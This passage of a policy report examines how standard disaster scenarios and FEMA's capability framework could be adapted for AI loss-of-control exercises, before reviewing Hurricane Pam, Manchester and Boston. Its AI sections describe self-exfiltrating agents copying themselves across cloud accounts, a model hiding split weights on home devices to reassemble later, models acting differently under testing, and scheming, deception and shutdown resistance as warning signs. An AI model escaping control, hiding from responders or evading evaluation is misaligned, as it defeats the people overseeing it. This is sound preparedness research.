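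In the first scenario, terrorists explode a 10-kiloton nuclear bomb in the business district of a large city. The working group assumed hundreds of thousands of casualties, total destruction within a radius of half a mile to three miles, and contamination over up to 3,000 square miles. More than a million people would flee on their own. Recovery would take years, and the economic cost would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

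The casualty estimate treats everyone in the path of the fallout as unsheltered for the first 96 hours, because the computer model could not track people as they moved. According to the same file, a person in the open receives 55 percent of the long-term fallout dose in the first hour, while someone who spends three days in a good shelter and then leaves receives about 10 percent in all. The working group thought that telling people whether to shelter or leave could well save more lives than rescuing those injured by the blast. An exercise that used the casualty figure unchanged would have the same number of victims however well the players warned the public.

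Planners broke the scenarios down into a Universal Task List of about 1,600 tasks and worked out which capabilities responders needed to perform them. For example, the nuclear scenario involves a mass evacuation, so the task list includes providing evacuation routes and identifying detours, and the matching capability is "emergency evacuation". There were 36 of these target capabilities, and a local government's size determined which ones it was responsible for. The lists had influence because states and cities would have to comply with the new system to keep receiving federal preparedness money, which came to about $3.6 billion in fiscal year 2005.

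### Why use the same disasters every time?

If one agency practices for a chlorine leak with ten casualties and another for a leak with ten thousand, they may reach very different conclusions about what they need. The working group gave this as a reason to make the scenarios the "design basis" for the National Exercise Program. The radioactive bombs in TOPOFF 4, for example, came from this set of scenarios.

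Repeating a scenario also makes results easier to compare. Comparisons were hard across the TOPOFF series because the attacks and host cities kept changing.

Stable scenarios help with budgets too. A city that needs a decontamination unit may have to buy the equipment one year and train the crews the next, which is hard to justify if the threat has changed.

Any program has to be selective. *Building a Contingency Menu*, an article on homeland security planning, quotes the national strategy's statement that the number of possible terrorist acts is "nearly infinite". To a large extent, though, different disasters make similar demands, so a short list of scenarios can stand in for a much longer one. The working group found that its scenarios required several of the same functions, such as treating mass casualties and helping people who had lost their homes. In July 2005 GAO found that most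 preparedness capabilities apply to every kind of emergency, although preventing terrorist attacks requires some unique ones.

### Problems with the list

When funding depends on a list of scenarios, people plan for those scenarios. Federal guidance for 2005 required exercises funded by certain grants to include terrorism, so a town mainly worried about floods would have had to rehearse a flood caused by terrorists blowing up a dam. First responders complained about the emphasis on terrorism. President Bush had told DHS to prepare for all hazards in 2003, but the department didn't agree to shift its focus until 2005, according to Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005).

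The list included a Category 5 hurricane hitting a major city, with 1,000 deaths and a million evacuees. Bea summarized it in March 2005, five months before Katrina. Listing a disaster evidently does little good unless someone then prepares for it.

The working group left out industrial and transportation accidents entirely, along with severe accidents at nuclear power plants. It had good reason to omit the nuclear accidents, since federal rules already required extensive planning for each plant. But a local official who treated the fifteen scenarios as a complete list of dangers would have missed some of the most likely ones.

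Bea also questioned how a community could measure its readiness against losses as vague as "billions of dollars". More precise figures, however, go out of date. The influenza scenario in Bea's summary had 87,000 deaths. A year later, the 2006 edition had 209,000 in a moderate pandemic and 1.9 million in a severe one. A hospital system that had prepared for the original figure would have faced a severe pandemic more than twenty times as deadly as it expected.

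Outdated assumptions can also last a long time. A draft of FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2021) still referred readers to the first planning scenario, fifteen years after the scenarios' 2006 edition. By then FEMA was expanding its advice to cover larger bombs and explosions in the air, but the scenario covered only a 10-kiloton explosion at ground level.

### What replaced the set after 2011

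The scenarios had helped carry out Bush's 2003 directive, which Presidential Policy Directive 8 replaced in 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System* explains that the new directive focused on the threats that posed the greatest risk. To support it, DHS led a *Strategic National Risk Assessment* that compared natural disasters, accidents and attacks. Core capabilities replaced the 36 target capabilities. The *National Preparedness Goal* (2011) attributes the change to experience since 2003 and to a wider focus that included mitigation, or reducing the damage a disaster can do. Communities now choose their own scenarios through a procedure called THIRA.

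The government thus stopped using a common set of disaster scenarios but kept a common list of functions. Gaps remain, however. The research organization CNA (2026) points out that the current framework has no distinct planning scenarios for a military attack or coercion by another country.

### Twelve scenarios for AI

No government has published a standard set of AI loss-of-control scenarios, but researchers have written many that a program could use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic cost.

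| Outcome | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 4 |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 |
| War | 1 |
| Cybersecurity incident | 1 |
| Economic disruption | 1 |
| Manipulation of people | 1 |

Stix and colleagues place each scenario on two dimensions. Severity is how many people the event harms, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI system from doing more harm and stopping whatever it has already started. If a system had released a virus, for example, switching it off would not end the resulting pandemic.

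Stix and colleagues use the same estimate of economic cost to measure both severity and persistence, so each scenario gets the same score on both. They consider the two roughly equivalent for these 12 cases and invite others to find a better measure. Exercise planners would do well to separate them. A system that quietly copies itself across rented servers might harm nobody but be very hard to remove, while one that blacks out a region might stop as soon as someone unplugs it. An exercise based on the first would test whether companies can search for the system together, while one based on the blackout would mostly test the emergency services.

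The 12 scenarios would make a poor fixed set as they stand. Four end in extinction, which leaves only eight with a response to practice. Stix and colleagues also selected scenarios whose cost they could estimate, not the most likely or the most instructive ones. The cheapest costs about $30 billion, well above their $1.4 billion threshold for a national-level event. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would probably fall below that threshold, in a category that they call deviation and do not count as loss of control. They accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, and responders are likely to see deviations first.

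Stix and colleagues also grouped the scenarios by outcome, because they found the chains of events leading to each outcome too tangled to classify. Emergency programs already rehearse pandemics, blackouts and cyberattacks. The unfamiliar part of an AI emergency is finding and stopping the system, and how to do that depends on how it got loose. A later Apollo Research project, from June 2026, may be more useful because it maps how automating AI research could lead to a loss of control.

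### Deriving scenarios from a system's structure

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used in aviation and other hazardous industries, produces scenarios by examining who controls what. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could cause them.
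2. They map the people, teams and programs in the system, the orders each can give and the feedback each receives.
3. For every order, they ask whether it could cause harm if nobody gives it, if someone gives it in the wrong circumstances, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence, or if it lasts too long or not long enough.
4. They work out what could make each of these things happen.

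*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies the method to an imaginary AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. One of the orders it examines is the safety team's command to kill an agent, which could come after the agent has done harm. The team might recognize the danger but lose time getting approval, or the warning might sit in a queue before anyone sees it.

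These two causes require different exercises. In the first, the alert arrives promptly and evaluators time the approval. In the second, controllers withhold the alert and evaluators watch whether anyone notices the problem another way. The agent keeps running too long in both, but the company would need to fix its approval rules in the first case and its monitoring in the second. Evaluators could easily miss this difference if the scenario began with the damage already done.

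STPA need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But STPA produces a long list of possibilities without showing which are likely, and different analysts would produce different lists. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that their hazards occur at any real company. They also analyzed only the company itself, leaving out the cloud providers and governments that would have to help if an agent escaped. If each company derives scenarios from its own structure, the results will be hard to compare.

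### What should stay the same?

A program of AI exercises should probably keep the players' tasks constant and change the story around them. In every exercise, players might have to recognize that a system is acting on its own, decide to stop it, confirm that it has stopped and warn outsiders. Evaluators should start and stop timing at the same points each time. For several years, planners should also keep the scale of the problem constant, including the number of machines involved and the services that fail, so that a faster response doesn't just reflect an easier exercise.

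Exercises should vary the first warning sign, the way the system escaped and the safeguard that failed, and players should not know these details in advance. Otherwise a company could learn the answers to one scenario without getting better at handling others. STPA is a good source of these variations, while a short common list of outcomes can set the scale of the scenarios. Each cycle should also include a scenario from someone outside the program, since the people who wrote the list are unlikely to notice what it lacks.

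Planners will need to revise assumptions about what AI systems can do more often than assumptions about earthquakes. Carlucci and colleagues point out that when a company upgrades its model, its monitoring may still be calibrated to the old one. A major upgrade would therefore be a better reason to revise the scenario than a fixed schedule. Changing the assumptions makes it harder to compare results from different years, but planners could run the old and new versions as tabletop exercises in the same year, with similar groups of players. If players did much worse on the new version, planners would know that the scenario had become harder.

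## Does AI loss of control fit FEMA's risk and capability framework?

FEMA uses its core capabilities to turn a hazard into numerical targets that planners can test in an exercise. AI loss of control only partly fits this framework. Planners could use it to estimate the damage from an escaped AI system and decide how quickly to warn the public, but it would give them little help finding and stopping the system.

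### Mission areas and core capabilities

FEMA's *Mission Areas and Core Capabilities* divides preparedness into five mission areas. Prevention stops acts of terrorism, and protection guards people and property against the greatest threats. Mitigation reduces the harm from future disasters. Response saves lives and meets basic needs after a catastrophe, and recovery restores infrastructure, housing and the economy.

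Three of the 32 core capabilities belong to all five of these areas: planning, operational coordination, and public information and warning. Most of the others, such as fire suppression (response) and cybersecurity (protection), belong to only one.

Many of these functions are useful in any disaster. If that includes AI emergencies, planners need new numbers but can keep the existing framework.

### From a hazard to a target

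Communities set those numbers through the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA), which FEMA's *National Risk and Capability Assessment* describes in three steps. First, a community identifies the threats and hazards that could affect it. Second, it gives each one a context, such as a place and time of day, and estimates the impacts. Third, it sets capability targets for dealing with those impacts.

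FEMA followed the same steps for the whole country in its *2019 National Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA)* (2019). Staff reviewed 55 sources, worked with 43 federal offices and programs, and listed 59 threats and hazards. With experts' help, they cut the list to the nine scenarios that would strain the country's capabilities most. The public version omits the details of two that FEMA considered too sensitive. FEMA estimated the scenarios' effects using 29 standard measures, such as the number of deaths and of people needing shelter, and wrote 22 standard targets.

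A simplified target might read, "Within __ hours of an incident, provide shelter for __ people." Communities use the same wording and fill in their own numbers.

Every year they measure how far they fall short, in a self-assessment called the Stakeholder Preparedness Review. If a state's target is to shelter 5,000 people within 24 hours and it can shelter only 3,000, it reports a gap of 2,000. It also reports what capability it has gained or lost since the previous year, and whether the gap is in planning, organization, equipment, training or exercises. For example, a shortage of cots would be an equipment gap, and staff not knowing how to open a shelter would be a training gap.

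States, territories, urban areas and tribes that receive certain federal preparedness grants must complete the review. FEMA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) proposed to continue the reporting unchanged. FEMA expects 256 governments to spend 88,779 hours a year on it, or about 347 hours each.

### An escape, worked through

In a hypothetical scenario, a frontier developer's internal research agents have copied themselves to outside cloud accounts. No single state would have all the relevant information, so a national team would do the assessment, as FEMA did in 2019.

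The team first has to decide whether the hazard is realistic. In 2019, FEMA accepted an incident if something similar had happened before, experts considered it realistic, or the federal government had already thought it serious enough to plan for. An escape could probably qualify on expert opinion. Somani and colleagues list autonomous replication among the warning signs researchers have already identified in advanced models.

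For the second step, the team adds context. Late on a Saturday night, a cloud provider notices strange bills and traces them to the developer's agents. Copies are running in 60 accounts at three providers. One provider can't tell which of its customers' machines are affected, so it shuts down a whole region of its cloud for 12 hours.

| Standard measure | Illustrative estimate |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 |
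| People needing shelter | 0 |
| Customers without communication service | 1.2 million |
| Businesses closed | 9,000 |
| Jurisdictions affected | 85 |
| Organizations involved in managing the incident | 16 |

All the damage in the table comes from the shutdown. If the provider had left its region running, no businesses would have closed, even though the agents would still be uncontained. None of these measures counts running copies or compromised accounts. A team looking for the scenarios that would strain the country most would therefore probably discard a quiet escape, although responders have the best chance of ending an escape while it is quiet.

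Gruetzemacher's three classes describe such an incident better. They sort incidents by how much infrastructure responders would have to disrupt to contain them. In Class 0, responders disrupt no more than a single data center. In Class 1, they impose serious restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network. In Class 2, they shut down critical infrastructure such as electric power. This could harm billions of people, and he would reserve it for the threat of complete human disempowerment. The hypothetical escape belongs in Class 1, but the scenario may be too mild, because Gruetzemacher thinks a system that has spread beyond one data center is unlikely to be in only two or three.

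In the third step, the team writes its targets.

| Capability | Illustrative target |
|---|---|
| Operational coordination | Within 2 hours of the first report, bring 16 organizations into one command structure and maintain it for 14 days |
| Public information and warning | Within 1 hour of a decision to shut down a cloud region, send instructions to 1.2 million customers and 9,000 businesses |
| Stopping the copies (no clear core capability) | Within 6 hours of the first report, suspend all 60 accounts in which copies are running |

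Emergency managers would recognize the first two. The third is harder to use because in a real escape nobody would know that there were 60 accounts, and responders who had suspended 45 might think they had finished. In an exercise, controllers could plant a known number of harmless stand-ins for the agents. If players found 45 of 60 in six hours, the gap would be 15, and evaluators could ask why those were missed. Perhaps ten were at a provider that wanted a court order, which is a planning gap, and staff had no tool for recognizing the other five, which is an equipment gap.

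The number of accounts might also grow while people argued. If it doubled every 12 hours, 60 accounts would become 240 within a day. A slow response to an earthquake leaves people without shelter for longer, but it doesn't usually quadruple their number. An epidemic can grow this way, as officials in Denver found during TOPOFF 2000. The time limit should ideally fall within what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, the short period when a capable system has become independent but has not yet set up backup copies elsewhere. Nobody knows how long that period would last, so six hours is only a guess.

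### When does the clock start?

Two of the targets start with the "first report", but it is unclear what would be reported in a loss of control. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection.

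Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, propose a set of warning signs. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats such as an approaching attack. Analysts list in advance the behavior that would worry them, then look for documented cases. The paper has seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that the system's operators did not intend
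- manipulating vulnerable users or operators
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal in new situations after appearing to learn the right one in training
- drifting away from intended behavior over time

They combine these with a scale of warning levels.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
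| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in deployed systems, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, and harm at scale |

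The fictional agents have acquired computing power without permission and made shutdown harder by copying themselves. If they also hid their actions, the case would have three indicators, which is one sign of Level 4. Planners could use this as a threshold for calling the government.

The scale would need some changes first. It mostly tracks how common worrying behavior has become across the industry, while a duty officer needs to know how serious a particular incident is. It is also unclear which levels apply to agents that a company uses only internally, since they are neither in a controlled test nor in customers' hands. The appearance of an indicator can't be enough to declare an emergency, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven have already appeared in experiments and in deployed systems. An exercise might work better with a simpler trigger, such as one confirmed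 copy of the model running on a machine that the developer doesn't control.

### Which capabilities carry over?

Most of the core capabilities could matter after an AI disaster, since the usual responders would have to handle a fire or blackout caused by an AI system. The table covers only the functions needed to deal with the escape itself.

| Function in the escape | Nearest core capability | Fit |
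|---|---|---|
| Bring companies and agencies into one structure | Operational Coordination | Good |
| Tell the public what is happening and what to do | Public Information and Warning | Good |
| Protect and repair computer networks | Cybersecurity | Good |
| Pass warnings between companies and government | Intelligence and Information Sharing | Good |
| Work out whose agents they are | Forensics and Attribution | Partial |
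| Restore services after the shutdown | Infrastructure Systems | Partial |
| Find every running copy | Screening, Search, and Detection | In name only |
| Suspend computing accounts | Interdiction and Disruption | In name only |
| Judge whether the model can be trusted again | None | None |

The four capabilities that fit well still need some work. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but warn that these defenses may not be enough to contain an AI system. The 22 national targets from 2019 cover only response, recovery and the capabilities that all five mission areas share. FEMA places cybersecurity under protection, and intelligence sharing under prevention and protection, so neither had a national target. The country could have met all 22 targets without anyone checking whether a cloud provider's warning would reach the right official.

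The partial fits could mislead planners. FEMA defines forensics and attribution in terms of terrorist acts, and an AI escape may involve no terrorist. Restoring infrastructure is a more serious problem. Faster restoration is nearly always better after a hurricane, but it may not be after an AI escape. Gruetzemacher divides the response to an escape into containment, which stops the system from operating freely, and threat neutralization, which removes it. If responders reconnect networks after containment but before neutralization, the system may be able to operate freely again. A target that rewards the fastest restoration would encourage them to reconnect too early.

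FEMA's definition of screening, search and detection covers locating threats of any kind, and interdiction includes halting them. On paper, these definitions are broad enough to include finding copies and suspending accounts, so a defender of the framework could reasonably object to the label "in name only". But FEMA assigns both capabilities to prevention and protection, not to response, and the people with the access to do this work are employees of private cloud companies. Classifying the work as interdiction would not settle what evidence they need before cutting off a paying customer, or who would pay if they cut off the wrong one.

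Deciding whether to trust the model again is the least familiar function. Responders must first confirm that no copies remain. Gruetzemacher describes how a hostile system could split its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hide them on people's home devices. A small program could then monitor the news and reassemble the system once officials relaxed containment. He suggests restarting computers in a diagnostic "safe mode" after an incident, but largely leaves verification out of his framework.

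The developer would then want to know whether it could use the original model again. The closest equivalent in ordinary emergencies is probably inspecting a contaminated building to decide whether it is safe to enter. An inspection doesn't change the radiation levels, but Somani and colleagues point out that an AI model may behave differently when someone is testing it. A model that passes its tests could therefore still be unsafe.

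### A hazard with no history

Planners can estimate the frequency of floods from past events, but nobody can do this for AI loss of control. FEMA's defenders reasonably reply that the framework is meant for hazards the country has never seen. In 2019 FEMA looked for realistic, difficult scenarios, and experts could judge those qualities where there is no historical record. The critical tasks in FEMA's targets also apply well beyond the nine scenarios. For example, a community that can warn a million people can do so even if nobody predicted the cause of the emergency.

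This answers the objection about frequency, but the lack of data causes a problem later in the procedure. When FEMA's staff found no modeling data for a catastrophic incident, they considered a similar incident that did have data. For an AI escape, the obvious substitutes would be an ordinary cyberattack or a cloud outage. Either would test public warning and restoring services. But players most need to practice searching for a system that adapts to their search, and an outage gives them nothing to search for, while ordinary malware does not usually adapt.

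Planners have had trouble with unexpected hazards before. *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management*, a RAND study (Briggs, Foran et al., 2024), says that existing ways of assessing hazards might not work as well as they once did, and that unexpected threats such as COVID-19 have strained many communities.

### Who should do the assessing?

An escaped AI system has no obvious location either. In 2019, FEMA's solution for such hazards was to choose the place where the incident would be most realistic and probably most difficult. Planners could assess the consequences of an escape this way, by choosing a metropolitan area whose hospitals and emergency dispatchers depend on one cloud region and estimating what those services would lose. This approach would not work for finding the system, because its copies could be in several countries and could move.

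The US system also relies heavily on local knowledge. The Congressional Research Service quotes Robert Fenton, who was leading FEMA in June 2026, as saying that emergency management works best when it is "locally executed, state-led and federally supported". The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) similarly states that preparedness is most effectively owned at the state, local and even individual levels. That makes sense for floods, because county officials know which of their roads go underwater, but they would not know how an AI developer monitors its agents.

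States could assess how long their hospitals and emergency call centers would cope without cloud services, which would be useful to know in any large outage. A national body would have to assess the search and the suspension of accounts, together with developers and cloud providers. The same executive order created a National Risk Register, according to Shalal (2025), and the federal government could list AI loss of control there as a risk that no state can assess alone. The annual reviews would not cover the national part of the work, because all 256 respondents are governments. FEMA can learn from them how many people a state can shelter, but not how long a cloud provider takes to suspend an account on a Saturday night.

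## Do exercises improve real emergency responses?

Setting capability targets and rehearsing for them is worthwhile only if people then respond better in a real emergency. The Hurricane Pam exercise is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that they do. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana worked through a fictional hurricane that flooded New Orleans. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. The executive summary of a 2006 Senate report, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, puts the death toll at more than 1,500. Tens of thousands of people along the Gulf Coast went without essentials for almost a week.

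### How Hurricane Pam came about

Louisiana had wanted a plan for such a storm since 1998, when Hurricane Georges turned away from New Orleans at the last moment. According to *Hurricane Pam*, the Senate report's chapter on the exercise, the state asked FEMA for planning money in August 2000 and got no response. The next year a new FEMA director, Joe Allbaugh, visited New Orleans, was surprised to learn that there was no federal plan, and asked for a proposal. FEMA paid a contractor $97,000 to gather information, but the project kept stalling because of budget problems and because FEMA had moved staff to homeland security work.

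In March 2004, FEMA approved more money that had to be spent by September 30. Planners normally write a plan and then test it, but Louisiana's planners had only six weeks, so they used the exercise to write the plan. They proposed 14 subjects, but FEMA found this too expensive, so they dropped six, including evacuation before the storm. FEMA officials later explained that other studies and plans already covered evacuation, while hardly anyone had planned for the aftermath. Senator Susan Collins, whose committee investigated Katrina, complains in Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) that the cuts also forced planners to simulate a less severe storm.

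FEMA hired Innovative Emergency Management (IEM), a company in Baton Rouge, for more than $500,000 and gave it 53 days to organize the exercise. More than 300 people took part, from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) and five volunteer organizations. Over eight days they worked in groups on problems such as search and rescue, shelter, medical care and debris. Two weeks later IEM turned their notes into a 120-page draft plan.

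The House Select Committee that investigated the response to Katrina found the plan very uneven. It included color-coded diagrams showing where to put traffic cones and trash bins at makeshift loading docks, but it did not identify the hospitals or airports that responders would use.

The participants had expected to finish the plan in later workshops. They postponed the one scheduled for September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel expenses. The Senate committee thought Louisiana should have considered paying the expenses itself. FEMA became more interested after the Indian Ocean tsunami that December, when its head of response told the agency's director, Michael Brown, that a large hurricane in New Orleans might kill more people than the tsunami had. Planners held a workshop on transportation in late July 2005 and one on medical care on August 23 and 24, just before Katrina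 made landfall on August 29.

Brown told reporters that he had followed the planning from the beginning but was "almost sure" the report had not gone to the White House (Sun Journal, 2005). The White House still knew about the danger. A deputy national security adviser had gone to New Orleans for a detailed briefing in November 2003 and reported back.

### What Pam predicted and what Katrina did

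| Subject | Hurricane Pam scenario and plans | Hurricane Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | Slow-moving Category 3 | Strong Category 3 |
| Flooding | Water tops the levees and floods the city | Levees breach and most of the city floods |
| Deaths | More than 60,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Evacuation before landfall | More than 1 million people leave and 300,000 stay | 1.2 million people leave in the last 48 hours |
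| Communications | 97 percent fail | Widespread failures leave commanders without information |
| Search and rescue | Boats and helicopters make thousands of rescues | Crews rescue thousands, but their organizations coordinate poorly |
| Buses | 600 buses and 1,200 drivers stand ready 50 hours before landfall | No level of government arranges them |
| Emergency medical care | Rescuers take people to three staging areas for triage | Rescuers use two of the three |
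| Hospitals | Generators fail before staff can move patients | Floodwater traps patients, and the plan for evacuating them is unfinished |
| Shelter | Evacuees need about 1,000 shelters | Shelter and housing plans prove inadequate |

The Pam scenario closely matched the kinds of problems responders would face in Katrina. Two days before landfall, FEMA warned in a briefing that Katrina would be worse than Pam.

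The number of deaths is the main exception. The difference between the 60,000 projected deaths and the 1,500 actual deaths does not measure the exercise's effect, because the projection came from a model with its own assumptions about the storm and how many people would stay. Nobody knows how many people Katrina would have killed without the exercise.

### What Pam improved

State officials said that Pam had greatly improved their contraflow plan, under which every lane of a highway carries traffic away from the coast. They changed the timing of traffic lights, arranged to stop road construction and coordinated more closely with private companies. Federal, state and local officials considered the evacuation by car a success. That success can't all be credited to Pam, since the transportation department also drew on experience from previous hurricanes, and planners had cut evacuation before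 landfall from the exercise.

The medical plans came directly from the workshops. Rescue crews would take people to the nearest high ground, and other teams would move them to a staging area where medical staff could decide who needed treatment first. During Katrina this worked for some people, but others spent days on dry ground without food or water because nobody had arranged further transportation.

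Even the unfinished draft was useful as a checklist. FEMA's senior official in Louisiana put IEM employees in the state and national operations centers to remind people what they had agreed to. In the early hours of August 28, the day before landfall, the night manager of the national center and her colleagues went through the plan. They found several federal tasks that nobody had started, though the draft had existed for a year.

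### Was the plan wrong or only unfinished?

Madhu Beriwal, IEM's president, defended the exercise by arguing that the planning was incomplete. She told senators in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006) that nobody had trained with the plan or practiced it, so its first test was Katrina. The House Select Committee's estimates support her, since writing an emergency plan can take up to eight months and training people to use it another six to twelve. Louisiana had 13 months between the exercise and the storm, so it might not have finished even with steady funding.

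The problems with bus planning are harder to excuse. At the July 2005 workshop, participants judged that their planning for moving people was less than 10 percent done. The head of emergency preparedness in New Orleans told them that the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. A FEMA transportation official, told to expect 75,000 evacuees a day, asked for 5,000 buses a day. The group's timeline had 600 buses, which could carry about 30,000 people at a time at 50 per bus. The draft plan also left unclear whether the state or the federal government would transport the people rescued.

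Officials therefore knew about the problem a month before the storm. They could start looking for drivers without a finished plan, but someone had to be responsible for finding them.

The participants also disagreed about what they had promised each other. Walter Maestri, who ran emergency management in Jefferson Parish, expected federal help within two or three days and said substantial supplies took 11 days to arrive. Some state and parish officials considered the plan a contract. Beriwal described it as a guide that state and local officials would develop into their own detailed plans. Scott Wells, a FEMA official, said the state had agreed to work on six subjects and had made progress on only one, medical evacuation. By then, all of them had reasons to blame someone else, but an improvement plan with named owners and deadlines would have settled much of the argument before the storm.

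The plan was unfinished, and its approach to evacuation was also wrong. A 2002 FEMA study had found that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transportation. The exercise planners assumed that state and local governments would evacuate people before landfall, and concentrated on rescuing those who stayed. The House committee asked whether a plan that leaves 300,000 people in a flooded city can be acceptable.

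Other exercises had uncovered problems that reappeared during Katrina. TOPOFF 3, held less than five months earlier, had shown that officials did not understand the new National Response Plan. The Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) found that federal agencies were still unfamiliar with their roles under the plan, and that the Department of Defense had not acted on lessons from joint exercises with civilian authorities. Congress passed a law in 2006 that made national exercises compulsory, although officials had had more trouble acting on the lessons of exercises than holding them.

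### Manchester: a year to fix a known fault

On May 22, 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people after a concert at the Manchester Arena in England. A year earlier, police, fire and ambulance crews had practiced for a terrorist attack at a nearby shopping center, in an exercise called Winchester Accord. Specialist medical teams took more than two hours to reach the simulated casualties because of communication problems with the police. The ambulance service said in its debrief that the delay would "unequivocally" have cost lives, according to the BBC's *Manchester Arena attack*. Firefighters arrived an hour and a half late, according to evidence to a public inquiry reported in The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*.

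Much of the trouble came from the role of the force duty officer, the police officer who coordinates the first response to an attack. The officer in the exercise had too much to do, and so did the officer on duty on the night of the bombing. False reports of gunfire that night led him to declare an emergency plan for a roaming gunman. He did not tell the fire and ambulance services, and they could not reach him because so many other people were calling. For the first 40 minutes, only one paramedic was in the room where the bomb had exploded. The first fire engine took more than two hours to arrive.

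Sir John Saunders, who chaired the Manchester Arena Inquiry, called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to plan a better response, according to The Independent. Failures in the emergency response probably caused at least one death. The inquiry concluded that John Atkinson, who was bleeding from leg wounds, would probably have survived if someone had controlled the bleeding within 45 minutes. More paramedics should have reached him by then, and firefighters should have been there to help carry him out.

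Several people had known about the problem. A fire service officer contacted the police after the exercise to try to fix communications. Ng (2021) reports in *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* that police inspectors warned an assistant chief constable six months before the bombing about relying too heavily on the duty officer. June Roby, a police inspector who had designed part of the exercise, knew that the force needed a better plan but said that sorting it out was "way above my pay grade". The managers of TOPOFF had said much the same about the color-coded alert system. In Greater Manchester Police's *Statement in response to Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume Two Report* (2022), the chief constable admitted that the force had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises.

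Hindsight could mislead here, because Greater Manchester Police had held more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the bombing, and at least one was likely to resemble whatever happened next. One, in July 2016, simulated an attack in the same room. But the ambulance service's debrief and the inspectors' warning both predate the bombing and identified problems that later recurred. The large number of exercises also shows that a lack of practice was not Manchester's main problem.

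The case also shows how hard it can be to judge a real response. An independent review in 2018 called the emergency services' work "overwhelmingly positive" (Hearty, 2018, *Bravery and selflessness of first responders praised as lessons highlighted*). Four years later the inquiry concluded that the police had coordinated the response inadequately and failed to establish proper command from the outset (Police Professional, *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*). The inquiry heard evidence from 267 witnesses and had recordings that two police officers had made on the night. Recordings of telephone calls also showed that some written notes of those calls were wrong. In 2018, a researcher comparing the exercise with the response might well have concluded that the exercise had worked.

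### Boston: success with several causes

The response to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing is the most popular example of exercises working. On April 15, two bombs exploded near the finish line, killing three people and injuring more than 260. Everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. Police, doctors and ambulance crews credited years of practice together, including Urban Shield, a 24-hour exercise the city held in 2011 and 2012. The official after-action report, which Massachusetts released in 2014, also listed joint training and exercises among the reasons for the success.

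Their account is plausible, because ambulance crews had to distribute badly injured people among several hospitals quickly, and an exercise can teach this. But Boston also had unusual advantages. A medical tent near the finish line was full of doctors and nurses who were there to treat exhausted runners, and several major trauma centers were a short drive away. The bombs went off shortly before the afternoon shift change, when hospitals had two sets of staff available, and surgeons had fewer routine operations because it was a public holiday. Bystanders made tourniquets out of belts and clothing. With all these advantages, Boston might have saved most of the same people without any exercises.

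The exercises did not prevent every problem. During the search for the bombers, large numbers of officers went to the suburb of Watertown without orders, and some fired without proper control. The same after-action report criticized both.

### What researchers have measured

Most studies of exercises come from health care and public health. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) reviewed this literature and found evidence that exercises improved participants' knowledge and confidence and exposed gaps in plans. It found much less evidence about what happened in later emergencies.

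To address this gap, Skryabina and colleagues surveyed and interviewed health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in the United Kingdom in 2017 (*The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident*, 2020). Those who had taken part in earlier exercises generally felt better prepared. This is more relevant than a questionnaire at the end of an exercise, because these workers had since faced a real attack. But the study measured how prepared they felt, not how quickly or how well they treated patients, and people who volunteer for exercises may be more confident to begin with.

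Newer reviews have found few strong studies to add. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (2025) started with 353 search results and 86 studies from the 2017 review, and kept 15. One of the 15 is Dausey and colleagues' account of 31 tabletop exercises, which relied on participants' self-evaluations, debriefs and after-action reports. *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises* (2022) found only ten papers that reported evaluations of health preparedness exercises among 5,578 records. These totals are small partly because the reviewers asked narrow questions, but they also suggest that organizations hold far more exercises than anyone studies.

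Many evaluations rely on participants' opinions. In 2024, officials in four countries used a tabletop exercise to prepare for a respiratory disease pandemic. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85 percent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared afterwards. But people who have just spent hours on an exercise may not be the best judges of whether it worked.

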